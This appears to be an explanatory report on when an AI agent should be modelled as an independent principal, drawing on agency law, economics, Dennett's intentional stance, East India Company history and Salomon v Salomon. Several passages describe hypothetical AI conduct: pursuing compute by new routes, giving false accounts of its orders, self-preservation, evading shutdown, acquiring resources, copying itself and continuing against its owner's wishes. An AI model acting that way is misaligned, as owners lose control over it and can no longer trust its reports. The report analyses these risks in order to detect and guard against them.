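# When to treat an AI system as an independent principal rather than an instrument

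## What it means to be an instrument, an agent or a principal

Lawyers and economists who study delegation distinguish the principal, the party whose purposes an action serves, from the people and things that carry it out. An agent acts on a principal's behalf and has some discretion over how. An instrument is a thing a person acts through, such as a hammer or a spreadsheet, and has no aims that need separate attention. An entity can move from one category to another. Corporations began as instruments of crowns and investors, but courts, governments and rivals gradually came to deal with them as parties with purposes of their own, to bargain with, guard against or hold to account. AI companies now sell systems that plan and carry out long tasks under little supervision, and lawyers and AI researchers are asking whether some of those systems have changed in the same way. An independent principal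 is an entity that people do best to model as acting for purposes of its own, whoever made or owns it.

### One purchase under three descriptions

In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) describes Operator, a program OpenAI released in January 2025 that ordered groceries and booked flights by typing, clicking and scrolling in a web browser. The industry uses the term "AI agents" for such programs, meaning models that plan and act through software tools. Two weeks after the release, a Washington Post writer reported that Operator had spent $31 on a dozen eggs. In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) cite the story when they ask how the law should handle erroneous purchases.

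If the program is seen as a faulty tool, somebody finds the missing price check, adds a spending cap and asks the supplier for a refund. Desai and Riedl lean towards this view. They argue that AI agents are fundamentally software, and that the interfaces through which they place orders can restrain them at least as well as the law restrains a human agent.

If the program is a disloyal agent, the account holder has to ask whose interest the purchase served. The supplier may take a commission from the shop, or the shop may have paid for its place at the top of the list. The remedies are disclosure, an audit of past orders, different terms or another agent. Disloyalty can happen without anyone at the supplier meaning harm. *Agents Aren't Agents*, an anonymous position paper submitted to a 2026 machine-learning conference, traces disloyal behaviour in AI agents to technical failure and to interests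 that providers embed in the design.

The remaining description is that the program made the purchase for purposes of its own. This is easier to imagine if it had bought computing time instead of eggs. Repairing the price check may then achieve little, because a system that pursues computing time can look for another way to get it. An audit that relies on the system's own account of its orders may be worthless. The account holder should cancel the card and the passwords before investigating, much as security staff would with an intruder.

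A receipt showing that an AI system overspent is consistent with the system being an instrument, an agent or a principal, but later events can help show which it is. If a bug fix ends the overspending, that suggests a faulty instrument. If the excess rises and falls with the supplier's commissions, the system may be acting as the supplier's agent. If the overspending reappears by a new route each time somebody closes the old one, the system may be pursuing a goal of its own, as a principal would.

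### Four meanings of "principal"

American lawyers mostly class a program as an instrument of the person who uses it. A principal, by contrast, is one side of a consensual relationship. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, the American Law Institute's 2006 summary of the common law, which Kolt quotes, the principal must assent to the agent's acting "on the principal's behalf and subject to the principal's control", and the agent must consent. The person typing the request is not always the principal. In an example from *Agents Aren't Agents*, a traveller tells an airline's AI agent to book a flight for under $300. The program serves the traveller's interests, but the traveller is at best a third party, someone the airline deals with through the program. The same would hold for a grocery program that the shop runs.

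Economists define agency more loosely than the *Restatement* does. Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, define it as a contract under which one or more persons engage another to perform a service that involves "delegating some decision making authority". On that definition, a company's stockholders are the principals of its managers. Kolt points out that the *Restatement* denies that shareholders and directors stand in a relationship of "true agency". Game theorists use the term "principal" even more loosely. The lecture slides *Moral Hazard* (2006) define the principal simply as the player with less information.

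In computer security, a principal need not have purposes. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, defines a principal as the entity to which a system grants authorizations, and so as "the unit of accountability". Microsoft's *Security Principal* describes an entity with an identity that the system can authenticate, usually a human user but sometimes an autonomous program such as a backup routine. An AI agent therefore becomes a security principal as soon as an administrator gives it an account. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, proposes giving AI agents identities that administrators can tell apart from human ones, and linking each agent to a specific user so that somebody remains accountable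 for what it does.

AI developers have added another meaning. According to the news site The Decoder, Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude uses "principals" for the parties whose instructions the model should weigh: Anthropic itself, the businesses that build on its software, and end users. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out a similar ranking without relying on the word. OpenAI's fixed rules come first, followed by its system-level instructions, the application developer's instructions, the user's instructions, and defaults that context can override. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that a user who asks to be roasted generally will be, because the request outranks a default policy against abuse, but no user can override the rule against helping with a bomb. Text from a website has no authority, so the model should ignore a shop's page that tells it to buy the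 most expensive eggs. The model's own earlier messages have no authority either. The ranking covers the parties a model is supposed to serve and does not include the model itself as a party.

Below, "principal" on its own means the party for whose purposes an action is taken. The legal and economic definitions share this idea, and it leaves open whether the party is a human being. Kolt quotes a 1996 computer-science definition that says an autonomous agent acts "in pursuit of its own agenda", which is close to the opposite of what a lawyer means by "agent".

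### The principal-agent problem

Delegation can go wrong even when nobody breaks a rule, because the principal often sees the result but not the work. Economists call this problem hidden action.

An owner hires a buyer to look for a bargain that would save her $200. A careful search finds it with probability 0.8, a careless one with probability 0.4. The buyer needs $20 to compensate him for the effort of a careful search, and he will take any job that leaves him no worse off than staying at home. If the owner could watch him, she would pay $20 for a careful search and expect to gain 0.8 × $200 − $20 = $140. She cannot watch him, so she has to choose a pay scheme.

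| Pay scheme | Buyer's expected gain if careless | Buyer's expected gain if careful | Owner's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 whatever happens | $20 | $0 | $60 |
| $50 for a bargain, otherwise nothing | $20 | $20 | $120 |
| $30 for a bargain, otherwise a $20 fine | $0 | $0 | $140 |

Under flat pay the buyer is careless and the owner loses $80. A $50 bonus is the smallest that gives him reason to take care (where the two columns tie, an extra cent would make him choose care), and it costs her $20 more than watching him would have. The fine recovers everything, but only if the buyer has $20 to lose. If he has no money, she has to use the bonus instead.

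Jensen and Meckling divide the costs of agency into three parts, and each has a counterpart here. Monitoring costs are what the principal spends to control the agent's behavior, including through pay schemes. Bonding costs are what the agent spends to guarantee good conduct, such as a $20 deposit that he forfeits if he fails. The residual loss is the harm to the principal from whatever divergence remains between the agent's decisions and the principal's interests.

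The table works because the buyer has purposes of his own. He dislikes effort and likes money, and the contract uses those preferences to motivate him. In this sense, every human agent is also a principal. It is unclear whether an AI agent has purposes of its own. A program without assets resembles the penniless buyer. A program whose behaviour does not depend on what it earns does not fit in the table, and researchers dispute how much agency theory predicts about such systems.

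### When to ascribe aims

The philosopher Daniel Dennett offered a way to decide whether to treat a system as an agent, at least when predicting its behavior. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987) and earlier essays, he described three ways to make such predictions. An observer who takes the physical stance reasons from the system's material make-up and the laws of physics. One who takes the design stance assumes that the system will work as its designer intended, as people do with an alarm clock. One who takes the intentional stance ascribes beliefs and aims to the system and predicts that it will do whatever would serve those aims if the beliefs were true.

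Daniel Dennett's standard case for the intentional stance was a chess computer. An opponent at the board can get usable predictions at once by assuming that the computer is trying to win and can see the position, whereas tracing its circuits would be hopeless and reading its code would be slow. The stance also works on a thermostat, which "wants" the room at 20 degrees, but there it adds nothing to a description of the switch. The practical rule is to ascribe aims to a system when doing so predicts its behavior better than an account of its mechanism does.

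A mechanical explanation of the egg purchase might be that the program takes the first item on the page. To improve on it, an explanation based on aims has to predict something different, such as the program choosing an expensive item when a cheap one is listed first. The observer must also name the aim in advance, because almost any behaviour fits some aim invented afterwards.

Jensen and Meckling warned against thinking of a company as an individual. They described a firm as a legal fiction at the centre of many contracts, whose "behavior", like a market's, is the outcome of a process in which people with conflicting objectives reach a balance. We seldom treat the wheat market as an individual, they wrote, but we often make that mistake with organizations. The warning also applies to AI products. A trainer, a host, an application developer and a user all shape what the program does, so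 ascribing a single aim to the whole may hide conflicts among them. But under Dennett's rule, we should model a firm as a set of contracts only if that predicts its next move better than modeling it as one player. Critics such as John Searle have objected that a system could be predictable in this way and still understand nothing, but someone who has to guard a bank account against the system doesn't need to settle that dispute.

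### Modelling, legal standing and moral claims

We model a system as a principal in order to predict its behaviour and defend against it. Whether to do this is easy to confuse with two other questions. One is whether to give the system legal standing, so that it can own property, make contracts, and sue and be sued in its own name. The other is whether it has moral claims on us, for example because it can suffer.

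Whether we model something as an agent, whether it has legal standing and whether it has moral status are separate questions. Police model a smuggling ring as a party with aims and resources, but no court lets it register as the owner of a warehouse. A shell company can own the warehouse and sue the tenants, even though it does only what its one shareholder decides. Most people think a laboratory mouse has some moral claim on its keepers, though it can't sue or sign a contract. Kolt also keeps these questions separate. He uses agency law to analyse AI agents without arguing that they are agents in law, and he sets aside both legal personhood and moral status. From here on, this report covers modelling and legal standing but not moral status, which has a large literature of its own and depends on different evidence.

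### Five questions to ask of any candidate

Dennett's rule is too general to settle a particular case, and "purposes of its own" covers several things that can occur separately. Five narrower questions make the comparison between a trading company and a piece of software more exact.

A system has a *boundary* if an observer can tell it apart from other systems. The test is whether an investigator could establish that the same system took two logged actions. A company has a name and an entry in a register, but one AI model may run as thousands of copies at once, and its developer may replace it overnight under the same name. Booth and colleagues leave open whether an agent's identity should last or expire with its task, and whether to tie it to particular hardware, software or organizations. A clear boundary proves little by itself, since the backup routine also has one.

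The main question is whether the system holds stable *aims* that nobody gave it. An evaluator can test for them by changing the task, the user and the setting, and checking whether the system keeps steering towards the same result when no instruction calls for it. One bad outcome is not enough, because the system may have misread an aim that the user did supply, as in OpenAI's example of a user who asks an assistant to "clean up my desktop" and loses every file. OpenAI also forbids its models to adopt goals beyond their instructions, and names self-preservation, evading shutdown and accumulating computing power, data or credentials. That list is useful for deciding what to look for, but it is weak evidence about what the models do, since OpenAI concedes that its production models do not yet fully reflect the document containing this rule.

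A system can have aims without the means to pursue them. The question of *resources* is whether it holds and renews its own. The test is whether it could still pay for what it runs on without its owner's money and accounts. An assistant that books a business trip within an agreed budget of $4,000, another of OpenAI's examples, fails this test. Kolt reports that researchers have begun to test whether AI agents can acquire resources, for instance by creating a Bitcoin wallet, and whether they can copy themselves.

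*Continuance* is whether the system keeps going when its owner wants it stopped. An evaluator can test this by ordering the system to stop, then checking whether it has, along with any copies and any other agents to which it passed work. OpenAI wants every grant of autonomy to include a timer, after which the assistant stops acting until somebody renews the grant. Kolt quotes the law professor Jonathan Zittrain, who fears that people will set AI agents running and lose track of them, and who compares the result to debris in orbit. A forgotten agent may look as if it is resisting its owner, but it isn't if nobody has told it to stop. Even a system that keeps running against its owner's wishes may have no aims of its own. The worm that Robert Morris released on the internet in 1988 kept spreading after he wanted it to end, but it was a short program with no aims beyond those he wrote into it.

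The last question, *response to sanctions*, is whether the system changes course when it is penalized. The test has to separate the system's response from that of the people behind it. If a court fines a developer and the developer retrains the model, only the developer has responded. The result is positive if the system loses money or access of its own and then avoids the conduct that led to the loss, without anyone rewriting it. *Agents Aren't Agents* holds that AI agents cannot feel deterrence, and Kolt doubts that fines or social disapproval would work on them. Even if both are right, the system is not necessarily an instrument, because a fanatic ignores fines just as a hammer does. An assessor has to use the answers on aims and continuance to tell which of the two the system resembles. In either case, anyone guarding against the system must rely on limits to what it can reach.

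## The East India companies, 1600 to 1874

The English East India Company and its Dutch rival, the Vereenigde Oostindische Compagnie (VOC), began as instruments. Elizabeth I wanted trade and shipping, the rulers of the Dutch Republic wanted those and a weapon against Spain, and merchants in both countries wanted profit. By the 1770s the English company was taxing Bengal and paying its own army, and Parliament needed 85 years to take those powers back. If the companies came to have purposes of their own, they had them only through the people who carried out their every act, and those people could have acted otherwise.

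### What the two charters granted

On 31 December 1600 Elizabeth I made the Earl of Cumberland and 215 knights, aldermen and merchants into one corporation. According to the abstract of the charter at British History Online, the new company could buy land without limit, use a common seal and continue to exist as its members changed. It also had a monopoly of English trade with the East Indies for fifteen years. Members elected a governor and twenty-four directors every July, made by-laws, and could fine or imprison anyone who broke them. Other English subjects who traded there without a licence forfeited ship and cargo, half to the Queen and half to the company.

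Elizabeth could end the charter on two years' notice if the trade did not profit the crown and the realm. The company could send six ships and six pinnaces east each year, unless the royal navy had to put to sea. She did not explicitly grant it the power to wage war or conduct diplomacy, which *The Rise of the Company-State*, an online collection of documents, treats as a clear disadvantage against the Dutch.

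The States General, the assembly of the Dutch Republic's provinces, chartered the Dutch East India Company on 20 March 1602, after pushing several competing firms to merge. The company could make contracts with Asian rulers in the States General's name, build forts, appoint governors and judges, and keep troops (Reynders, 2009, *A Translation of the Charter of the Dutch East India Company*). Its monopoly ran for twenty-one years. In return, governors and soldiers swore loyalty to the States General as well as to the company, and the States General approved senior appointments and settled important questions that the board of seventeen could not agree on. When a director died, the provincial authorities chose his successor from three names. One clause protected the company against the state by forbidding anyone to use its ships, cannon or ammunition in the country's service without the company's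 consent.

### How the capital became permanent

Sixteenth-century merchants financed each distant voyage through a partnership formed for that purpose. When the ships came home, the partners sold the cargo, divided the proceeds and dissolved the firm. They could reinvest only if all of them agreed (Dari-Mattiacci 2017, *Legal Innovations, Long-term Investments and the Birth of the Corporation*). The English East India Company was a corporation, but it financed its voyages in much the same way. Its members raised £68,373 for the first voyage, and ibiblio's *The Constitution of the First English East India Company* compares what followed to a series of syndicates, each formed from among the members for a separate voyage. A new charter in 1609 made the company a permanent body politic, according to the encyclopedia entry *English East India Company (EIC)*. Its capital, however, remained temporary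 for about half a century.

This arrangement made it hard to pay for anything durable, such as forts, warehouses and treaties with local rulers. Suppose a fort costs £8,000 and saves the traders £2,000 a year for ten years. It is well worth building, but investors who will take their money out after three years save only £6,000. They will refuse to build it unless they expect the next subscribers to buy it at a fair price, and they have no assurance of that.

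The Dutch investors of 1602 committed their money for ten years, after which the directors had to present full accounts and any investor could withdraw his capital. *The Formative Years of the Modern Corporation* (Gelderblom, de Jong and Jonker, 2012) identifies the turning point as a series of memoranda by Cornelis Matelieff, an admiral who returned from Asia in 1608. Matelieff wanted a permanent base there and saw that existing investors would not pay for one so near the end of the ten years, so he proposed ignoring the liquidation. Isaac Le Maire, a former director, protested in 1609 that this would be illegal and unfair to shareholders.

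The directors tried to buy off the shareholders. Between 1610 and 1612 they awarded dividends of 162.5 per cent, or 10.4 million guilders on a capital of 6.4 million. This equalled a full refund plus ten years' interest at 6.25 per cent, so the directors could say they had returned everyone's money while keeping the business. They did not have the cash, so they offered mace and nutmeg, which most shareholders refused. The last instalment did not fall due until 1616. The States General allowed the company to continue. Gelderblom and his co-authors date that decision to July 1612 in this paper and to November 1613 in an earlier one.

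After that an investor could get out only by finding someone to buy his shares. The buyer paid the seller, and the company kept its ships and warehouses. *The Emergence of the Corporate Form* (Dari-Mattiacci, Gelderblom and colleagues, 2017) argues that partners could not fully bind themselves to this by contract, and that the law had to give the corporation something like a property right over the capital. A related protection, which lawyers call entity shielding, prevents an investor's personal creditors from seizing the company's assets ahead of the company's own creditors. An investor could now die or go bankrupt without forcing the company to sell anything. The directors had borrowed for the company on their own credit until 1623, when they refused further personal liability for its debts. All this happened more than two centuries before English judges, in *Salomon v Salomon*, spelled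 out that a company is a separate person from its shareholders.

English investors kept the right to withdraw their capital for longer than Dutch investors did. Dari-Mattiacci attributes this to politics. Merchants largely ran the Dutch Republic, whereas English merchants had to fear that the monarch would take the profits, and the right to withdraw protected them. On this account, the English company's capital became permanent in 1657, after the Civil War had put the crown under closer parliamentary control.

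Jennings (2024), in *The English East India Company's Transition to a Permanent Capital, 1600-1685*, doubts the date and part of the explanation. Oliver Cromwell's charter of 1657 is lost, but Jennings concludes from records of the discussions around it that it probably did not lock in the capital, though the share terms of March 1665 plausibly did. He also thinks the company's charter became safer because the government needed its saltpetre, an ingredient of gunpowder. If Jennings is right, English directors and investors agreed to lock in the capital, whereas the Dutch had needed the state to impose this, and the law mattered less than *The Emergence of the Corporate Form* maintains.

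Permanent capital let the VOC keep a standing presence in Asia. It eventually had about 100 ships there for local trade and defence, and a separate fleet sailing to and from Europe. English ships had to do both jobs, staying on in Asian waters before returning home. Dari-Mattiacci attributes the Dutch lead to the permanence of the VOC's capital. That can't be the only cause, since the VOC also started with about £540,000 by ibiblio's conversion, some eight times what the English raised for their first voyage.

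Susan Watson, a law professor, goes further in *Viewing Artificial Persons in the AI Age Through the Lens of History*, arguing that from 1657 the English board's duty was to the permanent fund and no longer to the shareholders' instructions. Jennings's evidence suggests that the board had less freedom than this implies. The shareholders' meeting, the General Court, could still vote to undo the new policies. After five years without a new dividend, it demanded one and got 10 per cent in 1671. Growing debts probably protected the fund as much as any duty did. The company borrowed £455,729 in 1672, mostly from people who held no shares, and by then a liquidation would have hurt much of financial London.

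### Whose purposes the Dutch company served

Making a fund permanent does not determine who directs it. *An Admiralty for Asia* (Gelderblom, de Jong and Jonker, 2010) describes the VOC's directors as agents with two principals, the shareholders and the States General, and finds that the state usually won. The States General wanted war against Spain and Portugal in Asia. By 1609 the fighting cost more than 400,000 guilders a year, and sales barely covered it. By then two prominent directors had resigned. The States General had also repeatedly warned the board to fight harder, and the board had responded by billing the government for soldiers and forts.

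Up to this point the company looks like a reluctant instrument of the state, but its men in Asia then began to take the initiative. Jan Pietersz Coen, who ran the trading post at Bantam on Java, asked in 1614 for the forces to take a permanent headquarters. The board refused, but in 1615 it agreed to buy far more spices, partly in the hope that sales would pay for his plan. In 1619 he captured Jacatra, which became Batavia and is now Jakarta. Two years later he took control of the spice islands with extreme violence. The VOC governed in Asia until the Dutch state took the company over in 1796 and let its charter expire at the end of 1799.

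### The English company in Bengal

In 1756 Siraj ud-Daula, the nawab (ruler) of Bengal, captured the company's settlement at Calcutta after its officials ignored his order to stop fortifying it. Robert Clive, a company officer, retook the town with troops from Madras. On 23 June 1757 he met the nawab at Plassey with about 3,000 men, two thirds of them Indian soldiers, against some 50,000. Clive had already made a bargain with Mir Jafar, one of the nawab's commanders, who held his troops back and became nawab himself. Clive took £234,000 for his part. A committee of the House of Commons later counted more than £2 million in presents that company employees had received in Bengal between 1757 and 1765.

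The company's men overthrew a nawab without orders from London. A letter took about six months each way, so by the time the directors could object, the men had installed a new government and spent some of the proceeds.

The company made a larger gain in August 1765, after it had won another battle, at Buxar. The Mughal emperor Shah Alam II gave it the right to collect the taxes of Bengal, Bihar and Orissa in return for 2.6 million rupees a year. Clive told the directors to expect annual gross revenue of about 25 million rupees and an annual clear gain of £1,650,900, roughly half the company's share capital. The company used the taxes to pay soldiers, who in turn secured its tax collection. Its three Indian armies grew from about 18,000 men in 1763 to 115,000 in 1782 and 154,000 in 1805.

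The people who made up the company wanted different things from this money. Its servants in Bengal, badly paid and often ill, wanted to make a fortune from private trade and presents and get home alive. The directors wanted cheap textiles to sell in London and as little war as possible. Shareholders wanted dividends at once. They pushed them from 6 to 10 per cent in 1766 and then voted for 12.5 per cent, before much of the Bengal money had arrived. Ministers wanted a share too, and in 1767 Parliament held the dividend at 10 per cent and the government took £400,000 a year from the company. Jensen and Meckling's description of a firm as a balance among people with conflicting objectives fits these years well.

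The company was very consistent, though, in collecting revenue. Famine killed millions of people in Bengal in 1769 and 1770, by some estimates a third of the population, yet Warren Hastings, the governor, reported that the collections of 1771 exceeded those of 1768. He acknowledged that his officials had kept them up by force.

Even so, the surplus disappeared, most of it spent on the army. Company employees sent their fortunes home through bills that the directors had to pay in London, and unsold tea filled the warehouses. A banking panic in June 1772 cut off credit, and the company, which had more subjects than the King had in Britain, could not pay its debts. The government lent it £1.4 million in 1773 and capped its dividends at 6 per cent until it repaid the loan.

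### What Parliament took away, and how quickly

The Regulating Act of 1773 required the company's directors to show ministers their correspondence from India on revenue, war and government. Parliament also named a governor-general, Hastings, with a council of four who could outvote him, and set up a royal court at Calcutta. Ministers still had no general power to give the company orders. In 1775 officials at Bombay began a war with the Marathas, the strongest power in western India, without approval from Calcutta. The Commons voted for Hastings's recall in 1782 and the directors agreed, but the shareholders overruled them and he stayed until 1785. On its own, the Act never brought the company under control, and Parliament replaced its central arrangement in 1784.

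Pitt's India Act of 1784 took political discretion from the directors but left them in charge of trade and appointments. A Board of Control, made up of ministers and privy counsellors, could direct anything that concerned government, war or revenue, and shareholders could no longer overturn a decision it had approved. The directors tested the Board in 1788 by refusing to pay for royal regiments, and Parliament passed another Act to settle the point. The change thus took about four years in London and far longer in India. The 1784 Act declared schemes of conquest repugnant to the nation's honour, but Richard Wellesley, governor-general from 1798 to 1805, conquered Mysore and much Maratha territory. Some ministers supported him, while the directors grew increasingly alarmed. As late as 1844 the directors used a power they had retained to dismiss a governor-general whom the cabinet wanted to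 keep.

In 1813 Parliament ended the company's monopoly on trade with India, leaving it a monopoly only on tea and on trade with China. The law worked almost at once, because private merchants had lobbied for it and had ships ready when it took effect in April 1814. The Acts of 1773 and 1784 had relied on the company's own people, six months away, to report honestly and obey, whereas rival merchants had a strong interest in enforcing the 1813 Act.

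The Act of 1833 ended the company's China monopoly from April 1834 and required it to close its commercial business. Its agents sold off the ships and warehouses over the next few years. Elizabeth had chartered it as a trading company without an explicit power to make war, but it now had an army and no longer traded. It went on governing India, in trust for the Crown, and Indian taxpayers paid its shareholders a guaranteed 10.5 per cent, or £630,000 a year.

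It took a rebellion to end the company's rule. In 1857 much of the Bengal army rose against its officers, and in August 1858 Parliament transferred the territory, the troops and the government to the Crown. The company survived as an office for distributing dividends until the government bought out the shareholders and dissolved it on 1 June 1874.

### A government from early on, or a trading firm that drifted?

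Victorian historians tended to see the company's rule in India as an accident. J. R. Seeley argued in 1883 that the English had never done anything great so unintentionally as the conquest of India. In his account, a firm of merchants defended its warehouses, was drawn into local wars and ended up ruling. Philip Stern's *The Company-State* (2011) rejects this sequence, arguing that the company was already a form of government by the later seventeenth century, with courts, taxes, soldiers and subjects, and that Plassey enlarged it.

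Jennings's figures allow a rough test of Stern's argument. Charles II handed Bombay to the company in 1668, and its officials set up a mint, courts, a garrison and a small navy there. By 1675 the town had about 60,000 people, but its revenue was still well below its costs. In 1678 the company valued its forts and other fixed assets, which its accountants called dead stock, at £216,483. By 1685 the figure was £719,465, or 194 per cent of the capital that shareholders had paid in. These sums are what the company had spent, not what the forts were worth to the trade, which if anything supports Stern's argument. The company went to war with the Mughal Empire in 1686 and lost.

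Stern has the better account of the period before 1757. A cautious trading firm might have built a few forts at a loss to protect its cargoes, but it is less likely to have run a colony of 60,000 people and attacked the largest power in India, as the company did. The older reading is right that London had no plan for Bengal, and it explains the scale better, because until 1765 the company was funded mainly by trade and credit. But "drift" is a poor word for what Clive did, because he chose to overthrow a nawab. He could do it because the company had already spent decades raising troops, signing treaties and governing towns.

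### The five questions

The company had a clear boundary on paper, with a seal, a list of shareholders and a name, though the body that Parliament dissolved in 1874 came from an early eighteenth-century merger between the company chartered by Elizabeth I and a rival. The boundary was much less clear in Bengal, where employees used the company's customs passes to move their own salt and tobacco free of duty. Mir Qasim, who became nawab in 1760, could not reliably tell their trade from the company's, and the dispute over it led to war in 1763.

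The English East India Company came to have aims that nobody had given it. Elizabeth I chartered it to trade, but long after everyone named in the charter was dead, their successors were defending a revenue, a territory and an income for shareholders, and they kept doing so through complete changes of directors and owners. A minister could predict fairly well what the company would do in London, where it lobbied, lent and bargained for each renewal of its charter, by treating it as a single actor with those aims. That model often failed in Bengal, where he would have done better to ask what Clive or Wellesley wanted.

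The company's resources were partly its own once its capital became permanent, and overwhelmingly so after 1765. Few organisations have come closer to funding themselves by force. Researchers now ask a much more modest question, whether software could pay for its own operation. Even the company was not fully self-sufficient, since it still needed the Treasury to rescue it in the crisis of 1773.

The case for treating the companies as independent principals is strongest on continuance. Investors could not dissolve the VOC in 1612, though its charter entitled them to their money. In 1782, the House of Commons could not get the English East India Company to recall Warren Hastings. A legislature could abolish either company if it was willing to, but the British Parliament became willing only after the Indian mutiny of 1857.

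The company usually responded to financial sanctions. The directors cut dividends, accepted supervision in exchange for loans, and gave up trade when Parliament guaranteed the shareholders' income. Sanctions on individuals were less effective. The Commons impeached Hastings, but the Lords acquitted him in 1795 after a trial that began in 1788, and Wellesley began his conquests within four years of the acquittal.

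## Salomon v Salomon and the company as a separate person

The East India companies gained their separate existence through individual charters from a queen and an assembly. In July 1892 Aron Salomon, a London boot manufacturer, gained much the same status for his company by signing a document with six relatives and registering it. By September 1893 creditors had taken the company to court. In the lawsuit over its debts, English judges had to decide whether it had ever been more than an instrument through which Salomon ran his business.

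### A bootmaker and his company

The facts come from the 1897 judgment in *Salomon v. Salomon & Co Ltd* by the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court. Salomon had traded in Whitechapel for over thirty years. Four of his sons worked for him and kept pressing for a share in the business. Under the Companies Act 1862, any seven people could form a company with limited liability if each took at least one share, so Salomon, his wife, a daughter and four sons each took one £1 share. The company then bought the business from him for over £39,000. Lord Macnaghten, one of the judges, thought the price extravagant and guessed that a sale on the open market would have left Salomon with at least £10,000.

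Salomon received about £1,000 in cash, £10,000 in debentures, and another 20,000 shares, which brought his holding to 20,001 of the company's 20,007 shares. The rest of the price paid off the old firm's debts. The debentures were a form of loan certificate that gave him first claim on the company's assets, so if it failed, his claim as a lender would come before those of its ordinary suppliers.

Strikes hit the boot trade, and the public bodies that had been Salomon's best customers split their orders among several firms. Salomon and his wife lent the company money. He also borrowed £5,000 at 8 per cent from Edmund Broderip on the security of his debentures and passed it straight to the company. When the company missed its interest payments, Broderip went to court, and a liquidator took charge of selling the assets. The proceeds covered Broderip's debt and left about £1,055, which Salomon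 claimed under the debentures. His claim left nothing for the unsecured creditors, who were owed £7,733.

### Agent, trustee or neither

The liquidator, suing in the company's name, first accused Salomon of fraud. That claim failed at trial because every shareholder had known the terms of the sale and the old business had been solvent. The trial judge, Vaughan Williams, then suggested a different argument, that the six relatives were "dummies" and the company was Salomon's agent. An agent who incurs debts for his principal can recover them from the principal, so on this argument the company could claim the £7,733 from Salomon and pay its creditors.

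The Court of Appeal also found against Salomon, but it treated the company as a trustee holding the business for his benefit. Its three judges thought he had used the 1862 Act for something Parliament never intended. Lord Justice Lopes said the Act contemplated seven members with "a mind and a will of their own", and that the other six members here were puppets. Lord Justice Lindley, who had written the standard work on partnership, called the scheme a device to defraud creditors.

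The House of Lords unanimously reversed the lower courts in November 1896. Lord Halsbury, the Lord Chancellor, argued that if the company existed in law, the business belonged to it and not to Salomon, and if it did not exist, it could not be his agent. This argument is weaker than it seems, because a company that exists can still be an agent or a trustee, as Lord Davey accepted. But the lower courts had no agreement that made this company Salomon's agent, and had inferred the relationship from his shareholding.

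Lord Herschell rejected that inference. In a popular sense every company carries on business for its shareholders, but this does not make them liable for its debts. Many respectable banks and manufacturers had recently turned themselves from partnerships into companies with the same owners, and on the Court of Appeal's reasoning those owners would again be liable without limit. If four people could convert their business this way, he saw no reason why one could not. Lord Macnaghten saw no problem with signatories who were puppets, because nothing in the Act required them to be independent or to have minds of their own, and promoters routinely made up the number with clerks and friends. Once registered, he said, the company was "a different person altogether from the subscribers".

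Lord Watson said the suppliers could have inspected the public register, which would have shown them who held the shares and the debentures, though he accepted that creditors never looked. Lord Macnaghten thought it a great scandal that debenture-holders could take everything in a liquidation. He believed trade creditors ought to rank ahead of them for recent debts, but the law did not provide for this.

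Academic lawyers disliked the decision. In *Turning Points of the Common Law*, the New Zealand judge Robin Cooke (1997) recalls that Otto Kahn-Freund called it "calamitous". Frederick Pollock thought that nobody could have expected such a ruling twenty years earlier, because the Act's drafters had meant "associated" to describe people who would otherwise have been real partners. Cooke thinks that Pollock was probably right about the history but that the Lords had the stronger argument. If a court may ask who really benefits from the shares, it has to decide how many shares Mrs Salomon would have needed, and the Act did not specify a number. In 1992, British law began to allow private companies with a single member, so they no longer needed nominal shareholders.

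### From the fictitious person to the registered one

Lawyers had struggled to say what a corporation is long before Salomon. The philosopher John Dewey recounts in *The Historic Background of Corporate Legal Personality* (1926) that Pope Innocent IV promoted the idea of the fictitious person in the thirteenth century. Innocent reasoned that a cathedral chapter had neither a body nor a will, so the Church could not excommunicate the chapter itself and had to sentence every member individually.

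In 1816 New Hampshire's legislature tried to take over Dartmouth College by rewriting the charter that the British crown had granted it in 1769. The trustees sued William Woodward, the college's treasurer, who had sided with the state and kept the college's records and seal. In *Dartmouth College v. Woodward* (1819), Chief Justice John Marshall, writing for the US Supreme Court, described a corporation as "an artificial being, invisible, intangible, and existing only in contemplation of law". The Court still held that the charter was a contract and that the Constitution forbade New Hampshire to impair it. Justice Joseph Story pointed out that a state could reserve the right to amend a charter when it granted one, and many states began to do so.

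Legislatures also stopped granting every charter individually. From 1811, New York let manufacturers incorporate by filing papers. In England, according to *Law and the Rise of the Firm* (Hansmann, Kraakman and Squire, 2006), Parliament had usually refused to incorporate manufacturers, and businesses had used partnerships whose trustees held the property instead. An Act of 1844 gave businesses a general right to incorporate, and in 1855 Parliament added limited liability as an option. Registration depended only on a list of formalities and not, as Elizabeth I's charter had, on whether the company's trade profited the realm.

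American judges then had to decide which constitutional rights these companies had. In *Santa Clara County v. Southern Pacific Railroad* (1886), railroad companies objected that California taxed the full value of their property, while other owners could deduct their mortgages. They relied on the Fourteenth Amendment, which Congress had drafted after the Civil War to protect freed slaves, among others. It forbids states to deny any "person" equal protection of the laws. The Supreme Court found for the railroads on the much narrower ground that state officials had included the value of fences they had no authority to assess.

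The court's reporter, Bancroft Davis, nonetheless wrote in the headnote, the summary printed above the opinion, that corporations were persons under the Amendment. He also printed a remark by Chief Justice Morrison Waite that the justices all thought so and did not want to hear argument about it. Waite had let Davis decide whether to mention this. A headnote has no legal force, but by 1889 the Court was citing the case as having decided the point. Giocoli (2022) notes that legal historians trace the American controversy over the nature of corporations to *Santa Clara*.

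### Limited liability and entity shielding

When Macnaghten called Salomon's company a different person, the practical consequence was a rule about which creditors could seize which property. One part of the rule is limited liability, which prevents a company's creditors from seizing its owners' other assets. The other is entity shielding, which protected the East India companies' capital from their investors' personal creditors.

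Suppose Ruth runs a bakery. She owes £80,000 to the bakery's suppliers and £80,000 to a cousin who lent her money for a house she has since lost. Neither debt is secured. Ruth and the bakery have £120,000 between them. The table shows who gets what if most of that money is in the bakery, and if most of it is in Ruth's savings.

| Where the £120,000 is | Separate company? | Suppliers get | Cousin gets | Ruth keeps |
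|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bakery £100,000, savings £20,000 | No | £60,000 | £60,000 | £0 |
| Bakery £100,000, savings £20,000 | Yes | £80,000 | £40,000 | £0 |
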